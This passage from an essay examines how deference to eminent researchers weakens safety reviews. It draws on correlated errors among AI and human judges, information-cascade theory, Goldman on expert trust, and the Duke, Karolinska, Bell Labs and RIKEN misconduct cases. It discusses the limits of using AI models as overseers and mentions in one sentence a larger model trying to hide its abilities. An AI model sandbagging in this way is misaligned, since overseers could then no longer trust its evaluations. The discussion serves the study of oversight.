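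Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But the annotators worked alone on everyday sentences, with no famous colleague present and no shared memo, so the estimate is probably too optimistic for a committee reviewing a star researcher's project.

Shared mistakes limit how far a company can avoid deference by asking several AI models to review the plan, even though a model has no career to protect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)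 both found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get better.

When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the three leading models reached the right majority verdict slightly more often than all eleven together. The effective number measures how much information a group loses through shared errors, and a group of poor judges can have a high one. A low number is a reason to doubt a unanimous vote, but a company can't use it to choose committee members.

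### Information cascades

Reviewers can reach the same opinion even if each has different evidence and nobody is afraid or star-struck. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

In the simplest version of their model, people decide one after another whether to accept or reject something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private impression of it, which is right, say, 70% of the time. Each can also see how the earlier people voted, but not why. The first person votes according to her impression. If the second person's impression agrees with her vote, he votes the same way. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. If both accept, the third person should accept even if his own impression is bad, because two votes in favour outweigh one impression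 against. The others therefore learn nothing about his impression from his vote. The fourth person is then in the same position as the third, as is everyone after him, so a hundred acceptances contain no more information than the first two.

This is an information cascade. If each person's impression is right 70% of the time, the model's formula gives a cascade in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, however many people vote. If just nine people compared their impressions and went with the majority, they would be right about 90% of the time.

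Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person votes first, everyone else should immediately follow, so later votes add no information. This holds even if the first voter knows only slightly more than the others. Later voters are better off if the first voter is slightly less accurate than they are, because the second voter will then use his own judgment and reveal some of what he knows.

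The same thing can happen in the worked example if the lead has endorsed a proposal and all three reviewers privately find something wrong with it. Each knows only about their own objection, calculates a 13.5% chance of a flaw, decides that the lead is probably right and approves. If they had shared their objections, they would have put the chance at 88%. Each reasoned correctly about whether the lead was probably right, but should have asked whether the risk was low enough to accept. Had they used the 4.8% threshold, all three would have objected.

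Bikhchandani and colleagues also suggest ways to avoid a cascade. It may be better for the least informed person to decide first, though they admit it is hard to see how such an order would arise by itself. A patient who wants a second opinion might do well not to tell the second doctor about the first. Because a cascade depends on so little evidence, a small piece of new public information can break it. In a safety review, that could be one test result that everyone can see. A cascade that started with a star would probably take more information to break, since the star's own evidence is better.

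In real review meetings, unlike in the model, reviewers can explain their reasons. If people can see each other's evidence as well as their votes, enough contrary evidence will eventually change the decision. Weizsäcker's players also stuck to their own clues more than the model assumes, which makes cascades less likely. The model fits best where a reviewer sees a list of colleagues who have already signed off and a box for the next signature.

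### Good reasons to trust an expert

In the worked example, the company knows that the lead misses 20% of flaws. Real reviewers don't know their colleagues' error rates, so whether they can reasonably defer depends partly on their grounds for thinking the lead reliable. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) replies that someone can lack the expert's reasons and still have good reasons to believe that the expert has them. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He had in mind a novice choosing between two rival experts, which is easier in one way than reviewing a project that only one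 person understands, because the novice can watch the rivals answer each other.

Agreement from other experts is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" of another person if they are just as likely to agree with that person when the person is wrong as when the person is right. He proves that a non-discriminating reflector's agreement adds no evidence, even if they agree only 80% or 40% of the time. So a reviewer who occasionally turns down a star's proposal hasn't shown that her approvals are evidence that a proposal is sound. They are evidence only if, among proposals the star has endorsed, she is more likely to approve a sound one than a flawed one.

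Reviewers can meet this condition without repeating the whole experiment. They can reach a conclusion independently, such as by running a different test. Goldman also allows for a reviewer who listens to the expert's reasons, thinks of objections the expert never considered, and agrees only after finding that those objections fail. This helps small teams, where the star may be the only source of information about the method, but it doesn't help with flaws that the star's evidence hides completely.

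An expert's interests are often easier to check than their arguments. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have chosen to study the more promising drugs. A project lead nearly always has an interest in the project going ahead, whether it is good or bad. That interest is therefore a reason to want other evidence, but a poor reason to reject a proposal.

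Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can judge today. Few people can predict a solar eclipse a century ahead, but everyone in the right place on the day will see whether it happens. Similarly, colleagues who couldn't have predicted how often a larger model would try to hide its abilities can still compare a researcher's written prediction with the result.

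A record of avoiding accidents is much weaker evidence. If a researcher has run 50 risky experiments and none has gone wrong, the true accident rate could still be nearly 6% per experiment, at 95% confidence. Some of the 50 may also have had flaws that happened to do no harm. And a record on small models may be of little use for judging a much larger one, which is often what reviewers have to do.

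## How did a senior scientist's standing weaken the review of cancer trials at Duke?

Joseph Nevins was a professor of cancer genomics at Duke University in North Carolina, with the kind of track record that universities trust. He had helped to found Duke's genomics programme in 2000. Anil Potti, a young doctor, joined his laboratory in 2004. Two years later they published a set of tests to predict which chemotherapy drugs would work against a patient's tumour, which seemed to be a breakthrough. Duke then used the tests to choose drugs for patients in three clinical trials. The tests didn't work, and some of the data behind them were false.

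The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) gives the fullest account of the case. The Institute, which advises the US government on health, took on the work in 2010 at the request of Duke and the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency that funds much American cancer research.

### What the tests did, and what was wrong with them

Each test began with cancer cells grown in a laboratory. The researchers picked out the cells most sensitive to a drug and those most resistant to it, then looked for genes that were more active in one group than in the other. From this pattern they built a computer model that doctors could use to predict whether the drug would work, based on gene activity in a patient's tumour. The breast cancer trial used tests for docetaxel and doxorubicin. One lung cancer trial used a test for cisplatin, and another used two tests to decide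 whether patients should get pemetrexed or vinorelbine alongside cisplatin. The three trials enrolled 127 patients by the Institute's figures, though other counts are somewhat lower.

Doctors at MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, wanted to use the same method and asked two of their statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to look into it. The pair began writing to the Duke team in November 2006. *Systems failure* (Ince, 2011) reports that they spent about 200 days on the problem because they had only part of the data and code.

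Many of the errors they found were simple. Some gene lists were off by one row, so they named the wrong genes. Four genes in the published cisplatin test didn't come from the data at all, and the paper had cited those four as a biological reason to believe the result. In a figure for the pemetrexed test, the labels for sensitive and resistant cells were swapped. A test with that mistake could steer patients towards the drug less likely to help them.

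They also objected to how the Duke team had checked its models. A fair check uses data that played no part in building the model, but the Duke team had mixed its test data with the data used to build the models. In a published reply in November 2007, Potti and Nevins admitted some clerical errors, defended the mixing and said the tests had succeeded on independent data.

That independent data was the worst problem. One set gave the wrong outcome for 24 of its 133 breast cancer patients. It listed twelve patients who had responded to treatment as non-responders and twelve non-responders as responders, so the totals were still correct and checking them alone would not have revealed the errors. The test seemed to work only with the false outcomes.

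### Checks that leaned on other checks

Journal reviewers were the first of several groups that could have stopped the trials before they began or soon afterwards. *Nature Medicine* published the main paper even though the paper attributed some of its results to a statistical test meant for a different kind of analysis. The Institute of Medicine thinks this should have prompted a statistician's review. Baggerly and Coombes submitted further criticisms in 2007 and 2008, and three journals rejected letters from them. Ince reports that one of these journals had decided the dispute was a statistical debate with no right or wrong answer.

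Duke's cancer centre normally oversaw the university's cancer trials, using experienced staff and independent monitoring. It didn't oversee these three trials, because Duke's genome institute helped to run them. The genome institute had little experience of clinical trials, yet its staff entered and managed the patient data. The databases weren't secure, so the investigators could have looked up individual patients' outcomes during the trials. The Institute of Medicine concluded that the cancer centre's full system would have prevented many of the problems or caught them early.

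The cancer centre's protocol committee reviewed the science, but it apparently relied on good journals having accepted the papers. Duke's institutional review board (IRB), the committee that protects people who take part in research, looked at safety, privacy and consent, and relied on the protocol committee for the science. The IRB also believed the trials didn't need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the FDA wrote in 2009 that they did. Potti wrote back to ask whether they still needed it after some changes, and when no answer came, the IRB decided permission wasn't necessary. The FDA has no record of receiving Potti's letter.

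A monitoring board oversaw the trials once they were running, but one member had worked with some of the lead investigators on closely related research, and Duke's conflict-of-interest process had missed this. In October 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes had warned that patients might be at risk, the board and the protocol committee both concluded that patients already in treatment faced no immediate added danger.

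The trials went through several layers of review, but the IRB relied on the protocol committee, which relied on the journals, which relied on data from Potti and his colleagues. One set of false data could therefore mislead them all, producing correlated errors across the university. Little of this reliance was clearly deference to Nevins. The committees behaved more like the inspectors who found fewer faults in circuit boards that a robot had already checked.

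The NCI learned that another of Potti and Nevins's tests was unreliable only after examining the data and code. Its staff had earlier approved a trial that included the test, a score meant to predict the course of lung cancer, without seeing either. They were worried enough, though, to insist that the score not guide anyone's treatment. When they asked for the data and code two years later, they found that the model was unstable and that they couldn't reproduce results they had accepted the first time.

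### A student's memo

By early 2008, Bradford Perez, a third-year medical student who had joined Potti's laboratory the previous August, had worked out much of this. He wrote a three-page critique, which became public seven years later (Perez (2015), in *The Med Student’s Memo*). When Potti didn't want to describe their methods fully in a joint paper, Perez had at first accepted this because he was "constantly reminded" that Potti "had done this before".

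Perez's doubts grew when he tried and failed to build his own test for sensitivity to radiation. Someone else in the laboratory took over and got it to work by dropping more than half of the 59 cell samples and keeping the ones that fitted the model best. Perez also found that the group's way of choosing genes could make a model look more than 90% accurate on random samples. He asked for all analysis to stop until somebody had validated the tests independently and blind. He wanted the checkers to get the data from the original sources, not through the researchers, which would probably have exposed the false outcomes.

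According to The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti’s Lab* (2015), which reported on emails that came out that year, an associate dean told Perez to take his concerns to Nevins. The dean said he wouldn't go with him because Nevins was a personal friend. In an email the night of the meeting, Perez wrote that Nevins had described the matter as more serious than sloppy research or a difference of opinion but short of research fraud, and had admitted to a serious conflict of interest. He added that Nevins had asked him not to send his critique to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, because that would in effect start an internal investigation.

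Perez agreed. In mid-April, Nevins and Potti promised to recheck every dataset they had posted. Six days later, the interim vice dean for medical education wrote to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute that nobody had alleged misconduct and that Perez and his mentors had parted amicably. The Cancer Letter argues that the fraud would have come out in 2008 if Nevins and Potti had kept their promise.

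Perez told the associate dean that he didn't think a formal investigation was necessary yet and that Nevins might handle the matter very well, so it would be too simple to say that the deans silenced a student who wanted a full inquiry. But he also wrote that he needed to get out for the sake of his health, and he was relying on Duke to support his application for another year's funding. His trust in Nevins, his exhaustion and his need for Duke's support are hard to separate, perhaps even for him. He gave up his place as an author on at least four papers and repeated his research year.

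The Institute of Medicine's committee never heard about this. Duke officials told it in 2011 that nothing had reached the right leaders through the university's hotline or other reporting channels. Yet Sally Kornbluth, the vice dean for research, had exchanged emails about Potti with the dean of the medical school in April 2008. Those emails don't show that either had read the memo, but by October 2010 Kornbluth was discussing "the Perez stuff" with Duke's chancellor for health affairs, The Cancer Letter reports. Duke told the newsletter that it had supported Perez when he raised his concerns and ever since.

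### The outside review

In September 2009 Baggerly and Coombes published a full critique in a statistics journal and warned that the tests might be sending patients to the wrong drugs. The NCI was already about to refuse a proposed trial of six Duke tests. It had noticed in the paperwork that Duke was using some of them on patients, and it contacted the university. Duke suspended the three trials in October, and its IRB hired two outside statisticians to review the science. Duke kept the reviewers' names secret so that they could be candid without fear of reprisal, and it planned to let them see all the data, software and analyses.

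This was a promising design, since the expert reviewers had no careers at Duke to protect. But the IRB asked them only whether the Duke researchers had dealt adequately with the errors of method that Baggerly and Coombes had reported, and whether the methods, as developed and as used in the trials, were still valid. It did not ask them whether the data were genuine. Baggerly later complained that most of the problems he had reported were in the data (Bloomberg Law, *Patients, Researchers Demand Further Prosecution in Duke Case*, 2015).

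The investigators under review also seem to have influenced what the reviewers believed. In their report, the statisticians agreed "with Nevins and Potti" that the pemetrexed test put no patients in danger, because no trial was using it. But one of the three trials had opened with that test two years earlier. The Institute of Medicine took this as a sign that the investigators had been in direct contact with the reviewers and able to mislead them.

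In early November, with the review under way, new data on the cisplatin and pemetrexed tests appeared on a Duke website. Baggerly examined the data and found that every sample used to validate the tests was mislabelled. He sent a report to Kornbluth on 9 November. Duke's leaders shared the report with Nevins, who asked them to keep it from the reviewers, and they did.

Duke has given several reasons for this. Its leaders said they had worried that the report might "bias" the review. According to the university's own post-mortem, quoted by Ince, Nevins strongly objected that Baggerly was intruding improperly on an independent process and that the new claims contained nothing new. The same document mentions a "commitment to fairness to the faculty" and, in an unusually open admission of deference, says that the university acted on Nevins's "conviction and arguments, and in recognition of his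 research stature".

Nevins's word should have been trusted less by the time Baggerly's report arrived. In early October, Nevins had told a reporter that an earlier study had validated the method blind, meaning that his team had made its predictions without knowing the patients' outcomes. Three weeks later, his European co-authors on that study said publicly that it hadn't been blind. Baggerly's report came 17 days after that.

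In December, the reviewers called the approach "viable and likely to succeed", but they also wrote that they couldn't find a description of the statistical methods detailed enough to let them replicate the papers' findings. According to Baggerly's slides from a 2012 talk, posted by MD Anderson (2012), the reviewers hadn't attempted an exact reproduction. Duke took the report as clearance and restarted the trials in January 2010. When Baggerly and Coombes asked to see the report, Duke told them it was confidential.

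The Institute of Medicine estimated that a thorough review would have taken four to six weeks of intensive work, and doubted that anyone had encouraged the reviewers to be that thorough. Kornbluth later said the outcome would have been different if Duke had told the reviewers to consult Baggerly or Lisa McShane, the NCI statistician who had been trying to reproduce Duke's results.

### How the trials ended

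In April 2010 NCI staff discovered that one of their grants to Potti was partly paying for the cisplatin trial. They felt this entitled them to demand the data and code for that test, and when they got them, they couldn't reproduce the results. In late June the NCI told Duke to find the original raw data.

On 16 July, before Duke had finished investigating, The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to have been a Rhodes Scholar. Duke put him on leave. Three days later, 31 statisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the NCI's director about the trials, and within a week of the newsletter's report Duke had suspended them again, this time permanently. William Barry, a Duke statistician, then checked the original measurements behind one of the cisplatin validations and found that they differed from the figures Duke had given the NCI. With the original measurements, the test's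 apparent success disappeared.

Potti resigned in November 2010. Duke then contacted 162 co-authors of 40 of his papers, and by August 2011 it expected to retract two-thirds of the papers in whole or in part. None of the co-authors had called for a retraction before Duke contacted them, although at least one had voiced doubts in private. Bloomberg Law reports that Holly Dressman, a researcher in the group, had emailed Nevins that the data behind one test were "a big mess".

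The discovery of a false claim on Potti's CV stopped the trials within a week, after three years of statistical criticism had failed to do so. Harold Varmus, the NCI's director, told The Cancer Letter that the CV mattered only because it drew attention to the deeper problem. One reading is that the criticism began to be taken seriously once Potti had lost his reputation. But the NCI was already increasing its scrutiny and might well have forced the trials to stop within months.

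### How much of this was deference?

Fraud by itself explains a good deal of the review's failure. Even a reviewer with no respect for Nevins could have approved the tests if he had only false data to go on. Nevins says that he was deceived too. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Nevins defends Duke response to flawed data*, he told the Institute's committee in March 2011 that he had thought the dispute was about statistical methods, had adjusted them, and had felt reassured when other studies seemed to confirm the findings. Those studies also turned out to have bad data. He thought the university had done "a very good job" of responding, but the committee's chairman, Gilbert Omenn, called the response dismissive.

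Duke's leaders trusted Potti's data because Nevins vouched for it. If Nevins's account is right, he had trusted Potti, his junior colleague, and hadn't checked the data himself.

Technical difficulty also mattered. Duke's leaders said that they had seen the dispute as an argument about arcane methodology, though a claim that every sample has the wrong label isn't especially arcane. Few deans could have settled the dispute themselves, which was a fair reason to hire two statisticians but not to keep evidence from them, since they could have understood it.

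Unclear authority helps explain how the trials started. Robert Califf, Duke's vice chancellor for clinical research, told the committee that lines of authority in the genome institute had been ambiguous and that there had been "numerous missed signals". But unclear authority doesn't explain the decision that the university's leaders made in November 2009, because they knew it was theirs to make.

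Conflict of interest is the most serious rival explanation. Nevins and Potti had helped found a company to sell the tests. Duke began negotiating a licence with the company in early 2009 and had an agreement by January 2010, when the trials restarted. Kornbluth said she hadn't known about these interests at the time. Duke also had a reputation to protect. A leader's decision to withhold the critique could be explained equally well by a wish to protect Duke's income or reputation or by sincere belief in Nevins.

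In his testimony, Califf acknowledged both that Duke worried about its reputation in any controversy and that it had to be especially careful in assessing the work of "an esteemed senior faculty member", without separating the two. It isn't clear whether he meant that such work needs harder scrutiny or gentler handling. Kornbluth said more plainly that one of the main lessons was the need to balance trust in investigators with a long record at an institution against doing what an adequate review requires.

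Perez and Nevins both made claims about the same laboratory, so the case allows a rough comparison between the treatment of a newcomer and that of a star. The deans presented Perez's detailed critique to his funder as a disagreement about methodology, while Nevins's objection was enough to keep a report away from the reviewers. The comparison isn't clean, since Nevins knew far more about genomics than a medical student and Duke had its own reasons to prefer his answer. Still, the post-mortem gives his stature as a reason, which is stronger evidence of deference than most cases offer. Deference probably did the most damage when Duke sent Perez to Nevins and when it let Nevins decide what the reviewers would see, because both decisions let the person under suspicion control the inquiry.

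### Reforms and blame

Duke Today's *Duke Taking New Steps to Safeguard Research Integrity* (2012) describes plans for a "data lockbox" that records who alters research data and when. Duke also took the genome institute's staff out of running clinical trials, told investigators to declare patents to the IRB, and appointed an ombudsperson for people who feel unable to confront a superior. An internal committee recommended that statisticians take part in all research of this kind. The Institute of Medicine called on researchers to settle every detail of such a test before validating it, and to make their data and code public. In Simply Statistics' *Some thoughts from Keith Baggerly on the recently released IOM report* (2012), Baggerly welcomed these recommendations and thought an FDA review would probably have caught several of the problems.

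Most of these measures deal with bad data. A lockbox might well have revealed the switched outcomes, but it wouldn't have stopped Duke's leaders from giving a critique to the man it criticised. Kornbluth's proposal comes closer to addressing that problem: a university with its own conflict of interest might ask another university to help with the review.

In November 2015, after a five-year investigation, the federal Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct. He admitted no wrongdoing and accepted five years of restrictions on federally funded research. The Cancer Letter's *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) pointed out that the finding didn't mention the university's responsibility. A Duke spokesman welcomed the finding for absolving colleagues "unwittingly associated" with Potti's actions.

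Four members of the Institute's committee, DeMets, Fleming and colleagues (2016), objected in *Institutional Responsibility and the Flawed Genomic Biomarkers at Duke University* that the Office had focused entirely on one man and overlooked Duke's failure to oversee his work or investigate it properly. The Office has limited means to do more, because it has no subpoena power and depends on universities to investigate their own staff. Federal rules also define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so a dean who defers to a respected colleague has not committed it.

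## Do other misconduct cases show the same pattern?

Duke had false data, a company to protect and a leader who controlled what the reviewers saw, so its failure could be unique. Oversight failed at different points in three other scandals, but each time somebody's standing took the place of a check. That person wasn't always the one who did the work. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm hired a surgeon despite his references. At Bell Labs, an industrial laboratory in New Jersey, a young physicist's invented results got past his co-authors and managers. At RIKEN, a government-funded research institute in Japan, senior scientists backed a spectacular discovery without properly checking the data.

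### A surgeon with bad references

Paolo Macchiarini drew worldwide attention in 2008 for transplanting a specially prepared windpipe from a dead donor. Two years later, the Karolinska Institute recruited him as a visiting professor, and its partner, Karolinska University Hospital, hired him as a part-time surgeon. *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016), the university's external inquiry, found that the vice-chancellor had started the recruitment and dealt with Macchiarini personally, although the decision was formally someone else's. The head of the department Macchiarini was joining had the impression that the vice-chancellor had already decided and that the procedure was a formality.

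Meanwhile, people elsewhere in Europe sent the university unsolicited warnings. They mentioned a blocked professorship in Italy, doubts about his research and falsehoods in his CV. Nobody put these warnings in the file or passed them to the recruitment committee. The vice-chancellor saw a general summary and didn't ask for more. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Heckscher*, an account of the inquiry's press conference, Sten Heckscher also described emails in which a head of department was told exactly what to achieve but assured that she was free to decide.

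So the department head may have been deferring to the vice-chancellor at least as much as to the surgeon. Hans Wigzell, who ran the university until 2003, told Science|Business that people lower down follow the rules more loosely once the vice-chancellor is involved (*Karolinska sharply criticised in enquiry into Macchiarini misconduct case*, 2016).

The hospital did test Macchiarini itself, with a trial operation. Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016), the report of an inquiry led by the physician Kjell Asplund, describes how his future colleagues admired his technique. But his former colleagues had worried about which operations he chose to perform on which patients, not about his technique. The hospital asked for references on his clinical work only at a late stage, and hired him despite what it heard, partly under pressure from the university.

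Umeå University's *Lacking respect of rules behind Macchiarini case* (2016) reports Asplund's finding that Macchiarini was only one of many people whom the university and hospital had hired haphazardly. If an institution is careless about hiring in general, its carelessness over one star isn't good evidence of deference, and the vice-chancellor's personal involvement is better evidence.

### Four transplants

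Between June 2011 and July 2013, Macchiarini gave three patients synthetic windpipes seeded with bone marrow cells, including one patient who received two. The first patient died after 30 months of severe complications, and the second died after four months from an unknown cause. The third spent years in hospital and died in 2017. Region Stockholm found that none had been in immediate danger before surgery, although cancer would probably have killed two eventually and infections seriously threatened the third. Nobody had tested this combination of material, cells and growth-stimulating drugs in a living animal.

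The hospital classed the operations as care for patients with no other options rather than as research, so no ethics board reviewed them. Asplund's team thought it very unlikely that a board would have approved them. Specialists from several departments met to discuss two of the three patients before their operations. These meetings could have been a check, but the specialists didn't discuss the risks or the scientific basis for the transplants, and people with important expertise weren't there. The meetings instead lent support to the plan and made it less clear who was responsible.

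The first patient's progress should have been the best evidence available for the later decisions. In November 2011 he returned to the hospital with worsening symptoms. That month Macchiarini published a paper on the first patient's operation in *The Lancet* and operated on the second patient. Asplund's team thought that overly positive accounts of the first case might have kept colleagues from questioning the next two, in which case those colleagues were judging the method by its inventor's report of his own results.

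The patients depended on him too. He worked at several other hospitals and was often hard to reach when complications set in.

The transplants stopped in 2013, when the head of thoracic surgery understood how badly all three patients had done and no longer let Macchiarini operate. The ear, nose and throat department and the university still wanted to keep him, but the hospital let his contract end that November. The university extended its own contract with him that year without evaluating his work. His department asked him to describe the work, then used a translation of his description in its proposal to the recruitment committee. The hospital may have lost confidence sooner because its managers had been less enthusiastic about him from the start and because it also had his patients to look after.

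### The doctors who complained

In 2014 four of the hospital's doctors reported that Macchiarini's papers made the results look better than they were. Three of them had co-authored some of those papers, according to Karolinska Institutet's timeline, *The Macchiarini case*. Attention turned first to whether the doctors had broken the law by looking at patients' records. Region Stockholm regretted this and said staff could see it as punishment for reporting wrongdoing.

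The university asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala, to examine the papers. In May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. In August the vice-chancellor, by then Anders Hamsten, cleared Macchiarini. Hamsten relied on new material in Macchiarini's reply and didn't ask Gerdin to assess it, so Macchiarini had the last word, much as Nevins had at Duke. Gerdin later told Science|Business that Hamsten had at first believed some of the stories about Macchiarini were inventions, and that it was no shame to be seduced by a very intelligent scientist. Even if that generous explanation is right, Hamsten could still have sent Gerdin the new material.

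Gerdin reviewed the case again on his own initiative and told Hamsten in December that he stood by his conclusion. A month later Swedish television broadcast a three-part documentary that showed what had happened to the patients. Hamsten resigned in February 2016, and the university dismissed Macchiarini in March. In 2018 the university found seven researchers responsible for misconduct in six papers.

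The criminal case took longer. In 2022 a district court convicted Macchiarini over one of the three patients and gave him a suspended sentence. The Svea Court of Appeal (2023) then sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for gross assault on all three, and Sweden's Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal. The appeal judges accepted that he had hoped his method would work, but found that he had understood the risk of injury and suffering and had been indifferent to it. A reviewer who correctly judges that a project lead sincerely believes in a project can therefore still know very little about whether it is safe.

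Asplund's team interviewed more than 60 people and concluded that groupthink had probably played a part, along with a bandwagon effect around Macchiarini, a surgeon who seemed exceptionally successful. They also described a "culture of silence" in which staff avoided criticising their superiors for fear of losing their positions. Interviews held after a scandal may not reliably distinguish people who were convinced from people who were afraid to speak up, because it is more comfortable to say that everyone got carried away than to admit to keeping quiet to protect a career. Heckscher's inquiry put more weight on the university's nonchalance about rules. Wigzell blamed individuals who weren't up to the job, while Gerdin blamed the lack of routines for spotting people like Macchiarini.

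### Results that only one man could produce

Jan Hendrik Schön had no great reputation when he joined Bell Labs soon after his doctorate. He gained one by reporting that organic materials could act as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Published Papers of Discredited Scientist Withdrawn*, he published more than 80 papers in leading journals.

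In May 2002 Bell Labs set up a committee under Malcolm Beasley, a physicist at Stanford. The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16 (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). Schön had reused data from one material to represent another in some figures, and had plotted a mathematical function instead of measurements in others. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reproduces a graph with two curves that supposedly came from separate measurements, but dividing one curve by 3.96 makes it match the other at every point but one.

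Colleagues supplied materials, but Schön made the devices, took the measurements and processed the data almost entirely alone. Nobody else witnessed any of the most important results. By the time the committee asked, he had deleted nearly all the raw data and no working device was left. A key machine in the German laboratory where he had done his doctorate also no longer produced films of the same quality.

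The work therefore depended on one person to an extreme degree. This helped to hide the fraud, because when only one person can make something work, everyone else's failure may look like a lack of skill. As other groups failed to repeat the experiments, physicists wondered whether the technique was simply very hard to master.

Schön's senior co-author, Bertram Batlogg, had a distinguished reputation. He asked for more data and experimental detail, but Schön would have supplied them. Other physicists couldn't understand why Batlogg never went to Germany to watch the experiments. John Singleton, then at Oxford, told Times Higher Education (*Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research*) that if one of his own postdocs had produced such results, he would have been "in the lab with him that night". Another co-author, Christian Kloc, had seen Schön take measurements and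 work long hours. Kloc later said that he had probably trusted Schön too much, but that he grew crystals for groups around the world and couldn't watch what each of them did.

Beasley and colleagues cleared every co-author of misconduct. The committee found it harder to judge whether they had met their professional responsibilities, because it could find no accepted standard for what co-authors owe one another. It reasoned that a co-author needn't answer for an entire joint project, but that responsibility depends on expertise, seniority and involvement. On that basis, it concluded that most of them had done enough. It left one case open, and Physics Today describes the committee's doubts about Batlogg, who might have been expected to insist on exceptional checks for such extraordinary claims.

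The committee also found that the co-authors' laboratory practices were normal for their fields. That counts against deference as the main explanation. Schön's colleagues seem to have trusted him as specialists generally trust each other, and they began doing so when he was a newcomer. His growing fame may have made it harder to doubt him later, but the committee's findings don't establish this.

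Managers at Bell Labs heard about problems with Jan Hendrik Schön's work in autumn 2001 and put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. That was a reasonable guess, since sloppiness is surely more common than fraud, but asking for the raw data would have been the right response to either, and it would have revealed that the data were gone. John Rowell, a former director, recalled that the laboratory had once reviewed its own work far more strictly than universities did, and said it looked as though "some of the old processes were forgotten or abandoned". After the scandal, Bell Labs required its scientists to archive their computer records and to post every manuscript internally for technical comments.

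The decisive evidence came in spring 2002, when physicists inside and outside the company noticed suspiciously similar figures in different papers. They could see the similarity without knowing how to make the devices.

### A discovery with famous backers

In January 2014, Haruko Obokata and her colleagues published two papers in *Nature* on a method they called STAP. They claimed to have turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells by soaking them in mild acid (The Japan Times, *10 years since STAP*, 2024). Obokata was a young unit leader at RIKEN's Center for Developmental Biology in Kobe, and one of her co-authors, Yoshiki Sasai, was the centre's deputy director.

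Bloggers pointed out problems with the papers' images in February, according to a timeline from JSPS, a Japanese research funding agency. RIKEN (2014) opened a preliminary inquiry on 13 February, the day its compliance office heard of the concerns. On 1 April, RIKEN's *Report on STAP Cell Research Paper Investigation* (2014) found that two of the six problems its committee examined were research misconduct. The committee also held senior co-authors responsible for failing to verify the data. *Nature* retracted both papers on 2 July.

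A second, outside committee examined how the centre had let this happen. According to The Japan Times' *Reforming Riken* (2014), the committee found that the centre badly wanted a breakthrough greater than that of Shinya Yamanaka, who had shared the 2012 Nobel prize for another way of making stem cells. The committee thought this ambition had led to the unusual way the centre hired Obokata and to Sasai's excessive secrecy about her work. It urged four senior figures to leave, including Shinichi Nishikawa, an adviser who had helped recruit her. The Japan Times (2014) reports that he did resign, but said he did so to be able to speak freely. Progress Educational Trust's *STAP cells department faces radical reform* adds that Obokata's superiors had accepted her primary data without enough scrutiny.

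Obokata had little standing, so colleagues who accepted the discovery may have been relying on the people who backed it. Secrecy is a simpler explanation for some of this, because colleagues can't question data they never see. Fox (2014), in *Prominent Japan Stem Cell Center to Undergo Changes*, noted that some of the committee's account of motives was speculation. RIKEN rejected the committee's advice to close the centre and chose to shrink and rename it instead.

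### Comparing the three

| | Karolinska | Bell Labs | RIKEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose standing mattered | Macchiarini, and the vice-chancellor who wanted him | Schön, once his results had made him famous, and Batlogg | Sasai and other senior scientists who backed Obokata |
| Who accepted it | Department heads, colleagues at planning meetings, a later vice-chancellor | Co-authors and managers | The centre's leaders and senior co-authors |
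| First known warning | Negative references, 2010 | Reports to managers, autumn 2001 | Questions about images, February 2014 |
| Who broke the deadlock | Television journalists | Physicists who compared published figures | Bloggers who examined published images |
| Time from first warning to dismissal or a finding of misconduct | More than five years | About a year | Less than seven weeks |

The most prominent co-author often hadn't done the experiments. Sasai put his name to Obokata's work, Batlogg put his to Schön's, and Nevins vouched for Potti at Duke. An outsider could easily assume that the famous co-author had checked the data, when he was trusting a junior colleague. In a safety review, a star's endorsement of someone else's experiment therefore deserves the same scrutiny as the experiment itself, starting with what the star has personally seen.

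The times in the table don't all start from the same point, because the warnings about Macchiarini came before the university hired him. But the university took two and a half years from the first formal complaint about his research, in June 2014, to make its first finding of misconduct, compared with 47 days at RIKEN.

One likely reason is that anyone could examine the images in the STAP papers or compare Schön's graphs. The evidence against Macchiarini was in confidential medical records, and the doctors who used it came under suspicion themselves. Most risky AI experiments resemble the Macchiarini case in that the evidence stays inside the company. Three cases can't prove the point, though, and the STAP papers' unusual publicity also brought them many more critical readers than most papers get.

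### What scandals leave out

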